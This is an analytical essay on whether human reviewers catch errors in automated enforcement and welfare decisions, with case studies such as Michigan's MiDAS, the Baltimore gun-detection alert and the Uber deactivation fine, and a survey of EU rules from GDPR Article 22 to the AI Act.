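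Many moral theories hold that harming someone is worse than failing to prevent an equal harm. When the state stops a sober driver, it causes the harm itself, whereas when it misses a drunk driver, it fails to prevent one. This difference should count for a lot when the state proposes to jail or shoot someone. It counts for less when the wrongly stopped person has to take a taxi and the alternative is a death.

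Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, describes the case of Robert Williams, who spent thirty hours in a Detroit jail because facial recognition software had matched him to the wrong man. Engstrom thinks that for every such story there will be one in which automation makes government more accurate or fairer, and warns that new procedures can weaken a government that is already too cautious. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the inference that machines must decide better because people decide badly. They argue that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations, which seems right for sentencing or taking a child into care but much less plausible for reading a number plate.

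Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that courts could enforce. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is more sympathetic to human involvement but agrees that the European version of the right has failed to ensure accuracy or protect dignity. Adam-Prassl proposes instead to involve people before, after and "above" the individual decision. Both proposals would have helped the victims of Robodebt more than having an official approve one debt at a time, but neither would do much for the widower at the red light.

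### What people find fair

People may obey automated decisions less if they resent them, which would be a practical reason to keep a person involved. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler links fair treatment by officials to greater willingness to comply, though Huq notes that a later review challenged the evidence. Huq also quotes work by Reuben Binns and colleagues in which some people thought the very idea of an algorithm making an important decision from past data was unfair.

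Preference surveys are harder to interpret. In a 2018 survey by the consultancy Accenture, most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care, but virtual care may still involve a human doctor. The baseball survey is also inconclusive, since many who rejected full automation still accepted a machine's final decision on challenged calls.

To isolate the effect of having a human decide, an experiment would have to give everyone the same decision after the same hearing and tell only half of them that a machine made it. It would also have to tell everyone how often the human and the machine are wrong. Otherwise, people who rate the human as fairer may only be assuming that the human is more accurate, and their ratings would not support an argument for human decisions that doesn't depend on accuracy.

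Even a large gap might not last, since The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people may come to demand decisions by AI. Public opinion is also only part of the case for a new right. Shany (2023) finds that those who have won recognition for new human rights relied on moral claims and an analysis of the problem as well as broad political support.

### A lock that beats the guard

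Suppose a block of flats admits only residents after eleven at night. The guard at the door mistakenly turns away 10 residents and lets in 30 strangers a year. The landlord replaces the guard with a lock that recognises faces. The lock turns away 5 residents and lets in 15 strangers a year, so it makes half as many mistakes of each kind.

Dignity is a weak objection to this lock, because a closed door is not violence and some residents will be glad that nobody sees what time they come home. The freedom to disobey isn't an objection either, because the guard was also there to keep people out. Responsibility is manageable if the landlord answers for the lock and can't pass complaints on to the supplier. Hiring a night receptionist to supervise the door would be a mistake if the receptionist couldn't open it.

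The lack of a hearing is a more serious problem. The guard turned away 10 residents, who could argue, but the lock's 5 refusals each leave a resident with nobody to talk to. All 5 might also involve the same woman, if the camera has trouble with her face, and then the lower total does not help her.

Mercy can change which decisions should count as mistakes. All 30 strangers were recorded as mistakes because the rule admits only residents. But suppose 2 of them were running from an attacker. The guard was right to break the rule for them, and if the lock kept both out, its refusals were wrongly counted as correct. The corrected totals are 38 mistakes for the guard and 22 for the lock. The lock still makes fewer mistakes, but those two refusals may be the worst mistakes made at that door all year.

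The landlord could keep the lock and add a bell that reaches someone with the power to open the door. Strangers would ring it and tell false stories, and a tired attendant would believe some of them. If the attendant let in all 5 residents and both people in danger, the bell would reduce the total number of mistakes as long as fewer than 7 extra strangers got in a year. Anyone who thinks leaving a person outside with an attacker is far worse than admitting a stranger should accept more than 7.

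## Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Laws and policies that require a human check assume that officials can usually tell a system's mistakes from its correct decisions. This is partly right. Reviewers readily reject mistakes that are common and obvious, as they did with the traffic cameras in Athens and Queensland. They do much worse when the machine is nearly always right and its few mistakes look plausible. They may not help at all when the mistake is in the rule itself.

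### When the machine is usually right

Automation bias can cause a reviewer to approve a false trigger because a machine produced it, or to overlook a breach because the machine raised no alarm. This is partly laziness, but someone who has checked hundreds of correct results also has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and searching for a mistake takes effort and almost never finds one. Overruling the software is also riskier than agreeing with it, because an official can blame the software for a wrong fine they approved but can cite only their own judgement if they cancel a correct one.

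*TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, revisits a paradox that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. The operator also has little to do until something goes wrong. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was watching television on a phone. American investigators faulted the driver, and also faulted Uber for doing too little to make sure the driver was watching the road.

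Even an alert reviewer can increase the total number of mistakes. Suppose a camera system produces 10,000 triggers, of which 100 are false. The reviewer catches 60 of the false ones but also wrongly dismisses 2 percent of the 9,900 correct ones, which is 198. The review raises the number of mistakes from 100 to 238, made up of 40 innocent drivers who are fined and 198 guilty drivers who are not.

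That may still be an improvement. The reviewer spared 60 innocent drivers but let off 198 guilty ones, or about 3.3 guilty drivers for each innocent one. Keeping the reviewer makes sense for anyone who thinks that fining an innocent driver is worse than letting four guilty ones go. The trade-off is different for an alcohol lock, because each correct trigger that the reviewer dismisses lets a drunk person drive.

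### Experiments

In the newest experiment that the EDPS describes, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's research centre, studied 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions. Some decided without AI, while the others received recommendations from either a system designed to reduce bias or a version without that design. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they often put their employer's interests ahead of fairness even when the employer had not asked them to. If reviewers can't tell a fair recommendation from an unfair one, their approval doesn't protect against bias.

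Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was more accurate. Most agencies would want to automate a task when the machine is better at it, so they should expect a reviewer to reduce overall accuracy somewhat. However, the meta-analysis counts all mistakes alike, and as the camera example shows, an agency might accept more mistakes in total to avoid some of the worst ones.

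A 2023 experiment in *Radiology* clearly demonstrated automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. The radiologists saw each full image along with a suggested category, presented as the output of an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

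Giving reviewers an explanation of the machine's answer can make their decisions worse. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases. Their choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce overreliance if the task is hard and the explanation is simple. One way to reconcile these results is that an explanation helps when it makes the machine's answer easier to check. For example, a close-up of the object that the software classified as a phone lets an officer quickly see that it is a vape, while a line of text reading "phone held near ear" only restates the software's conclusion.

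None of these experiments involved fining anyone or locking anyone out. Choosing an antidepressant is difficult, and there may be no clear answer for a reviewer to find. Deciding whether anybody is in the passenger seat is easier, which is probably why the Athens officers did better than the radiologists. The experiments are a better guide to how well reviewers will do once the software no longer mistakes empty seats for passengers and its remaining errors would fool a person too.

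### Ben Green's critique

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of such algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, while others require that an official keep discretion or have meaningful input. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that nearly all of these policies rest on an untested belief that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggests that they mostly can't. The policies also cause harm by making it acceptable to use a faulty algorithm as long as somebody is there to correct it. This gives the agency and the vendor a false sense of security and lets them blame the official for the algorithm's mistakes.

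Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The agency would have to show how many bad photographs officers catch, not just promise that an officer will look at every photograph.

Reviewers in Athens and Queensland rejected many false flags, so the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong for the simplest kinds of enforcement. But the Athens cameras support the other half of the argument, because the police could use such error-prone software only with officers checking it. Those officers spent most of their time on cases where the police couldn't prove an offence.

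The EDPS shares much of this scepticism and lists twelve common assumptions about oversight that it considers flawed. One is that a decision stops being automated once a person supervises it. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it acted alone. Another of the twelve assumptions is that oversight can make up for a defective system. This belief may discourage an organisation from testing the system properly.

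It is hard to tell from the outside whether a particular group of reviewers has stopped thinking. According to an audit cited by the EDPS, Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. Officers could be approving every recommendation without much thought, or the system could be right 95 percent of the time and the officers could be overruling it exactly when they should. It is impossible to tell which from the agreement rate alone, without finding cases where the system was wrong and checking what the officers did.

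### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan accidentally produced evidence of this kind on a large scale. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. MiDAS decided many of the cases alone and passed others to an investigator. The agency later reviewed every case from the period in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the official counts, from which the last column follows:

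| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed | Findings reversed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Accounts of MiDAS usually give an error rate of 93 percent. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that figure from an earlier review, which found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases (Michigan Building Trades, 2017). The final figure of 85 percent covers far more cases, so it is the better estimate for the fully automatic findings.

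The error rate was half as high when a person was involved, but the agency did not choose at random which cases to send to an investigator. This comparison overstates how much investigators helped if they received the cases with more evidence, and understates it if they received the difficult ones. Even with a person involved, the error rate was 44 percent, and the agency later withdrew nearly 10,000 of these findings.

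A progress report from three months earlier helps to explain the number. By then the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5 percent. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down the reasons:

- In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and so concluded that the person had worked in weeks for which they claimed benefits.
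- In 15 percent, reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something new.
- In 7.5 percent, the agency already had the missing information on file, but it had arrived after the decision.
- In 5 percent, the agency had not overpaid the person at all.
- In the remaining 0.5 percent, the state's hearing office had sent the case back.

The main cause was therefore the same mistake as in Robodebt, except that the averaging was over quarters instead of years. An investigator who checked the computer's division would have found no error, because the mistake was in the built-in averaging rule. Investigators' findings relied on that rule until the US Department of Labor disallowed it. Without the averaging cases, the reversals fall from 47.5 percent to about 13 percent of the cases reviewed. That is still high, but much closer to what one might expect from busy officials with incomplete files.

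A reversal also did not always mean that the person had done nothing wrong. The agency reversed the averaging cases unless the employer supplied wages for each week, and many employers were slow to do so. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most of the reversals across the whole review involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. This is a failure of context estimation, because fraud depends on why two figures differ, and MiDAS could compare the figures but had no measurement of the reason.

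The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and gave the decisions to trained staff, but mistakes continued. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41 percent of all the cases they heard. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so this does not mean 41 percent of all decisions were wrong. The agency's explanation was that hearings often bring out facts it never had.

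Grant Bauserman's case shows how little an appeal could do at the time. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested online within the time limit. The hearing office sent the matter back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015, before considering his evidence. In September the agency concluded that he had been entitled to the benefits, voided its findings and returned the money.

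Bauserman and others sued. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The state agreed that October to pay $20 million, so the court did not have to decide whether everything they alleged was true. An earlier ruling had limited the case to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). The settlement, which a court approved in January 2024, covered about 3,000 people (University of Michigan, 2024) out of roughly 40,000 whom the system had wrongly accused.

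### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, reviewers in Baltimore County, Maryland, caught a machine's mistake within about two minutes, but armed police still came. The county's schools use Omnilert software to search camera footage for guns. That evening it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating a packet of crisps and was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice.

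Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

1. At 7:04 pm the software's alert went out for review.
2. By 7:06 the district's safety staff and a police liaison officer had looked at it and cancelled it.
3. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station because it was after hours.
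4. At 7:23 the first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Police pointed their guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him, The Banner reports. They found the empty packet. Omnilert's monitoring staff had missed the mistake, verifying the image and passing it on to the district. The district's reviewers caught it, but this did not stop the police response.

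The alert had gone to 15 people at once, five in the school system and ten in the police. The principal opened it on a phone and zoomed in on the video. Maryland's inspector general for education found that anyone doing this could easily overlook the text message with the cancellation, and the principal noticed it only after speaking to the police, according to The Banner. The district says principals get these notifications for awareness only, but a principal who sees what looks like a pupil with a gun is going to call somebody.

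In this override, the reviewers could withdraw the alert but not undo its consequences. Under prior confirmation, the principal would not have been alerted until the safety staff had decided whether there was a gun, and they would have decided there was none. Waiting for them would also have delayed an alert about a real gun by up to two minutes, which is serious in a school shooting. But the inspector general found that fewer than 1 percent of thousands of alerts had required a call to the police, so the delay would nearly always have been harmless.

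Four teenagers sued the company, the county and several officials on 17 November 2026, and the case has not yet gone to trial. *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) states that the alert gave a 90 percent probability of a gun. If so, the number was a very poor guide to whether to send the police. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the software is in more than 600 schools, by the company's own count.

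The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, which had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. His grandfather still believes that race played a part, and has asked whether the principal would have called the police about white pupils. The finding about the software doesn't answer his question, because the principal made that decision. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having everyone use the same app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. The plaintiffs want a court to bar the system until the county has proper procedures for verifying alerts and passing on cancellations, according to *Omnilert*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

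### Angela Lipps

Angela Lipps was babysitting at her home in Tennessee on 14 July 2025 when police arrested her for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Vagle reports in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that she spent three months in a Tennessee jail before authorities moved her to one in Fargo. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. By then she had been in jail for more than five months, and she left in midwinter in her summer clothes.

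A facial recognition program had picked her out as a likely match from billions of photographs taken from the internet. The manufacturer says trained police officers must independently corroborate a match. Vagle, a law professor, says it is unclear how much corroboration took place before the warrant. The West Fargo police acknowledged "a few errors", including their reliance on a partner agency's AI tools.

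Someone in Baltimore looked at the evidence and reached the right answer, but in the Lipps case nobody seems to have looked for the evidence that mattered until she was in jail. A second look at the photographs might not have helped. A search through billions of faces returns the people who most resemble the suspect, so even an innocent match will usually look a lot like the suspect. An officer who sees a resemblance between the two pictures learns almost nothing beyond what the program already reported. Bank records or a call to Lipps's family could have shown where she was without relying on her face.

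### Flagged houses in Dallas

Human review seems to work as a filter in Dallas, where the stakes are lower. The city has put 100 cameras on 50 refuse trucks. Software searches the photographs for dumped rubbish, graffiti and crumbling buildings, and gives each flagged property a "blight score" from 1 to 4. City staff review the results and decide whether to send a courtesy notice, take other action or do nothing. By 1 September 2026, the software had flagged more than 21,000 properties and staff had sent about 1,800 notices, according to *Dallas AI blight score* (Popular AI, 2026).

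Fewer than 9 percent of the flagged properties had received a notice. Staff may have rejected some of the other 19,200 flags as false, decided that others were too trivial to pursue, and not yet reached the rest. The published numbers don't separate these groups. Assuming the notices were correct, the software's error rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 19,200 flags were real, to 91 percent, if all were false.

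They also leave out what the software missed. To estimate both kinds of error, the city could have inspectors visit a random sample of flagged properties and a random sample of unflagged ones, without telling them which was which. These visits would be cheap relative to the programme's cost of about $2.6 million over three years.

Popular AI also points out that although a person decides who gets a notice, the software has a large influence on which houses that person looks at. Staff can sort cases by score, and officials told the city council that they might concentrate on properties with a 3 or a 4. If the software gave higher scores to old houses than to new ones with the same amount of rubbish outside, the owners of old houses would get more notices even if staff judged every photograph fairly.

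### What reviewers need

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions, all necessary for effective oversight: the overseer needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS adopts these with small changes, treating self-control as the freedom to overrule the system when appropriate.

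Baltimore's reviewers lacked effective power to intervene because their cancellation did not reach the principal in time. In the Lipps case, the reviewers lacked access to the facts. Self-control depends partly on working conditions, because people can't control their decisions well when they are exhausted or afraid. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. The EDPS reports that advisers could change the result but had heavy workloads and little training, and that some managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

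Reviewers who intend to check carefully may also fail to do so when their employer sets targets. Robodebt staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but managers wanted volume, so many employees processed the notices without a proper review. The professionals in the European Commission's experiment showed the same tendency even without pressure from a manager. Hiring more conscientious staff would not have changed the targets at Robodebt. An agency that keeps the money from fines, or a contractor whose fee rises with each fine, should therefore not employ the people who check those fines.

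An agency can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by secretly adding cases to which it already knows the answer. Airport security does this with a technique called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and immediately tells the screener whether they caught or missed them. The same method would work for fines. If a certain share c of the planted mistakes gets caught, and reviewers reject R real cases as false, then the number of real mistakes that got past them is roughly:

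R × (1 − c) / c

Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted mistakes, so the catch rate c is 0.8, and in a year they reject 800 cases that were not planted. They have then missed about 200 false cases. With only 50 tests, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 69 and 91 percent, so the number missed could be between about 80 and 360. The estimate also assumes that reviewers reject only false cases and that the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as real ones. Planting many obvious mistakes, such as images of empty passenger seats, would inflate the catch rate. The agency must also remove the planted cases before anyone receives a fine.

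Planted cases also help with attention itself. Vigilance falls when mistakes are rare, and planting some makes them less rare.

Reviewers are less likely to copy the machine if they record their own answer before they see its answer. The EDPS mentions radiology departments that encourage this. It is harder in enforcement, because officers know that the software has flagged every case they are sent. Mixing in photographs in which the software found no offence would solve this, and the officers' answers would also give an estimate of how many offences the software misses.

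A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers work separately. If each misses 40 percent of mistakes, and whether one misses a mistake is independent of whether the other does, both will miss only 16 percent. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph are likely to misread it in the same way, and a reviewer who knows a colleague has already approved the case has one more reason to agree. Giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as the driver's account, may work better.

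How long a check takes depends on what the reviewer has to decide. The EDPS points out that confirming that a picture shows somebody driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. An agency can record how long each case stays open. If officers approve fines in three seconds when it takes ten to read the number plate and look at both photographs, the agency knows that they are not checking, even if its policy requires them to.

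Recorded reasons are most useful when someone reads them together. A single approval with the note "wages exceed claim" looks reasonable. If Michigan's investigators had also had to record how they knew which weeks a person had worked, a large share of the files would have contained the words "quarterly average". A supervisor could have questioned the method after a few dozen cases, years before the agency had to review more than 60,000.

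## What does the law on automated decisions require, and how does it justify it?

Laws that require a human check on automated decisions differ most on timing. Some require a person to decide before the action takes effect, while others let the system act and give anyone affected a right to human review afterwards.

The table lists the main European rules outside policing and criminal punishment, which have rules of their own.

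| Rule | Action | When a person must decide | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 (EU) | Any decision with legal or similarly serious effects | Before, unless an exception applies, and then afterwards on request | In force |
| Platform Work Directive (EU) | Restricting, suspending or closing a worker's account | Before | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
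| Digital Services Act (EU) | Removing content or suspending a user | Afterwards, on complaint | In force |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Acting on a remote biometric identification | Before, by two people | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a (Germany) | Official decisions that involve discretion | Before | In force |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Any decision with legal or similarly serious effects | Afterwards on request, with stricter rules for sensitive data | In force |

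### Article 22, step by step

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that the article applies only if three conditions hold together:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing.
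3. It has legal effects for the person, or affects them to a similarly significant degree.

The CJEU interprets "decision" broadly, so an automated action can count as one even if it does not look like a ruling. A fine has a legal effect. Locking a courier out of an app may not change the courier's legal position, but the loss of income can be just as serious. A ticket gate that sticks for a minute or a roadside sign that flashes at speeding drivers would probably not qualify.

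The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) explains that European data protection authorities have consistently required human involvement to be meaningful. An official's name on the file is therefore not enough to place a decision outside Article 22.

Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the CJEU treats it as a prohibition that applies whether or not the individual invokes it. A company must therefore comply even if nobody objects. This reading also protects people who never learn that the decision about them was automated.

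The prohibition has three exceptions. A fully automated decision is lawful if:

- it is necessary for making or carrying out a contract with the person,
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or
- the person has explicitly consented.

Even then, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision. Article 22 states these rights expressly for contracts and consent, and the CJEU held that a law authorising automation must provide them too. The limits are tighter for sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

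Article 22 requires a human to make the decision beforehand unless an exception applies, in which case it allows full automation with later review. For public enforcement, the most important exception is for decisions authorised by law. Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory introduction, mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as something a law may authorise. A welfare department therefore needs a law from parliament before it can send automated debt notices.

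A parliament's power to do this has limits. The CJEU held that an authorised system must still comply with the GDPR's general principles, including the principle that personal data must be accurate. Under EU law, Robodebt would have been open to challenge on this ground even if a statute had authorised it, because it recorded people as having earned money in fortnights when they had earned none.

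The reasons for Article 22 mostly concern error and discrimination. According to the CJEU, its purpose is to protect people against the particular risks of automated processing. Recital 71 says organisations should use sound statistical methods, correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects. It also says people should be able to get an explanation and challenge the result, but it does not mention dignity.

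Concern about error would weaken if systems became more accurate than officials, but the right to contest a decision would still matter to anyone a system treated wrongly.

### When a score counts as the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual lending decisions.

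If that had settled the matter, nobody would have owed OQ a useful explanation. SCHUFA could have refused to give one because it hadn't made a decision. The lender might have been willing to explain why it turned her down, but it generally wouldn't have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The CJEU held that producing the score is itself the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low, and the CJEU relied on that finding. The judges reasoned that treating the score as only preparation would let companies avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

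Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the CJEU's first interpretation of Article 22. The ruling did not make credit scoring illegal. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU returned the case to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

In enforcement, too, one system often produces a fraud score and an official somewhere else acts on it. If a welfare office stops payments after almost every high score, calculating the score may count as the decision, even if an official signs each letter. In Queensland, by contrast, staff discarded nearly all of the camera software's flags, so a flag did little to determine the outcome.

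A weakness of the test is that a high rate of agreement with a system's scores, as with VioGén in Spain, doesn't show whether officials are checking them. The CJEU did not have to deal with this problem, since a bank that receives only a number can't check how SCHUFA arrived at it. An officer who can look at the photograph that led to a flag can check the flag, and a court could reasonably treat that officer's approval as the decision.

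### The fine against Uber

In a decision of 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty for automated decisions so far. It is the second-largest GDPR fine of any kind, after one Meta received for transferring European users' data to the United States (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of Uber drivers (171, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The complaint covered several matters and had already cost Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million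 for sending their data outside the EU, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

The new decision concerns account deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software checked for signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare, or trips that a driver accepted without intending to complete. If it flagged possible fraud, it suspended the account temporarily. Low customer ratings also led to temporary suspension, and persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", in CNIL's words, and that Uber had told drivers too little about the system.

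Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, based the objection on the sudden loss of income the decisions caused. A driver without access to the app gets no rides and no money from Uber, so the authority counted even temporary suspensions as decisions with significant effects.

Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never made them permanent without human review, and that drivers could dispute them. It denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" automates them, which would concede that it once did. The court hearing the appeal will probably have to decide what happened.

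Letting a driver dispute an automated suspension afterward makes the suspension lawful only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies, for example because the decision was necessary for Uber's contract with the driver. Otherwise, the article required a person to decide before the driver lost access.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 in Europe whom it deactivated for low ratings in 2021. This figure covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. Still, if the other years were similar, €825 million is a large fine for the number of drivers who permanently lost their accounts. The authority calculated it as a fraction of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, so it reflects the company's size more than the drivers' losses. The drivers would have to get compensation elsewhere. PersonalData.io,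 a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action.

### Staff who only sign

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already ruled on a harder case against Uber on 4 April 2023, in which people had taken part in the decisions. Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued because Uber had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said a specialist team had examined the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021.

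The appeal judges disagreed, holding that Uber had failed to show that the team's involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not talked to the drivers in person before deciding, and it had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had. In a parallel case the same court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how its software produced drivers' fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles.

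In the 2026 case, Uber argues in part that a person reviewed every permanent deactivation for fraud. After the 2023 ruling, it has to support that claim by showing what the reviewers looked at and that they could have reached a different result.

A company can prepare for that only by keeping records as it makes decisions. DLA Piper suggests that buyers ask, before buying a system, whether its logs will let them reconstruct how the system reached a decision, and whether the logs record each override and the reason for it. The same records would also let an agency find out whether its reviewers are catching mistakes.

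### Work accounts and social media accounts

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further than Article 22 for people who find work through an app. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. The rule protects the self-employed as well as employees. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

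This rule covers every suspension, so nobody has to argue about whether a short one is serious enough to count. The directive also has no general exception for contracts or consent. It therefore requires prior confirmation in the strict sense, and a platform that wants to be able to suspend a driver at three in the morning over an alleged attack on a passenger will need somebody on duty at that hour.

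The directive addresses some of the conditions that make human review fail. Reviewers must have the competence, training and authority to override the system, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. These rules would have helped the advisers in Polish job centres whose managers discouraged them from changing the algorithm's result. The platform must also give the worker written reasons no later than the day a suspension takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks.

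The main reasons given in the recitals are that workers should be able to contest decisions and that there is an imbalance of power. Automated systems now do much of what managers used to do, and workers often don't know which data a system uses or how their behaviour affects its decisions. For example, a driver who took a detour because the road was closed can't explain this if they don't know that the system treats detours as a sign of fraud.

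For ordinary users of online platforms, the Digital Services Act of 2022 requires much less. A platform may remove a post or suspend an account automatically, but it must tell the user why and whether it used automated means, and allow at least six months to complain free of charge. The act rules out full automation only when the platform decides complaints, which it must do under the supervision of suitably qualified staff. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules.

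The recitals justify this on the grounds that users should be able to contest decisions easily and get a fair outcome. The number of decisions is a practical reason to put the person at the end of the process, since a large platform makes far more decisions about posts than about workers' accounts. Leaving a threat or a fraudulent advertisement online until someone had looked at it would also harm other people. Requiring decisions "under the supervision" of staff is weaker than requiring a decision "by a human being", since one employee could supervise software that drafts thousands of replies.

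The distinction between workers and users is less clear in practice than in law. Like an Uber driver, a woman who sells clothes through a social media account can lose her whole income when the platform suspends her account. The Platform Work Directive does not protect her, because the platform does not organise her work. She may still be able to rely on Article 22 if she can show that the suspension affected her as much as a legal decision would.

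### Oversight by design: the AI Act

Data protection law gives rights to the person on the receiving end of a decision. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates the machine. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions,
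- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse the output, and
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Dividing duties between the manufacturer and this organisation makes sense because, as DLA Piper points out, a manufacturer can build an override button but cannot control how many cases the organisation gives each reviewer.

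Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve an output before it takes effect. A system that acts alone can comply if somebody monitors it and can intervene. The people affected will therefore often rely on Article 22 of the GDPR to get a human decision in their own case.

The exception is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement, usually from a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason stated in the recital is that an incorrect match has serious consequences. EU or national law can waive the requirement for a second person for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

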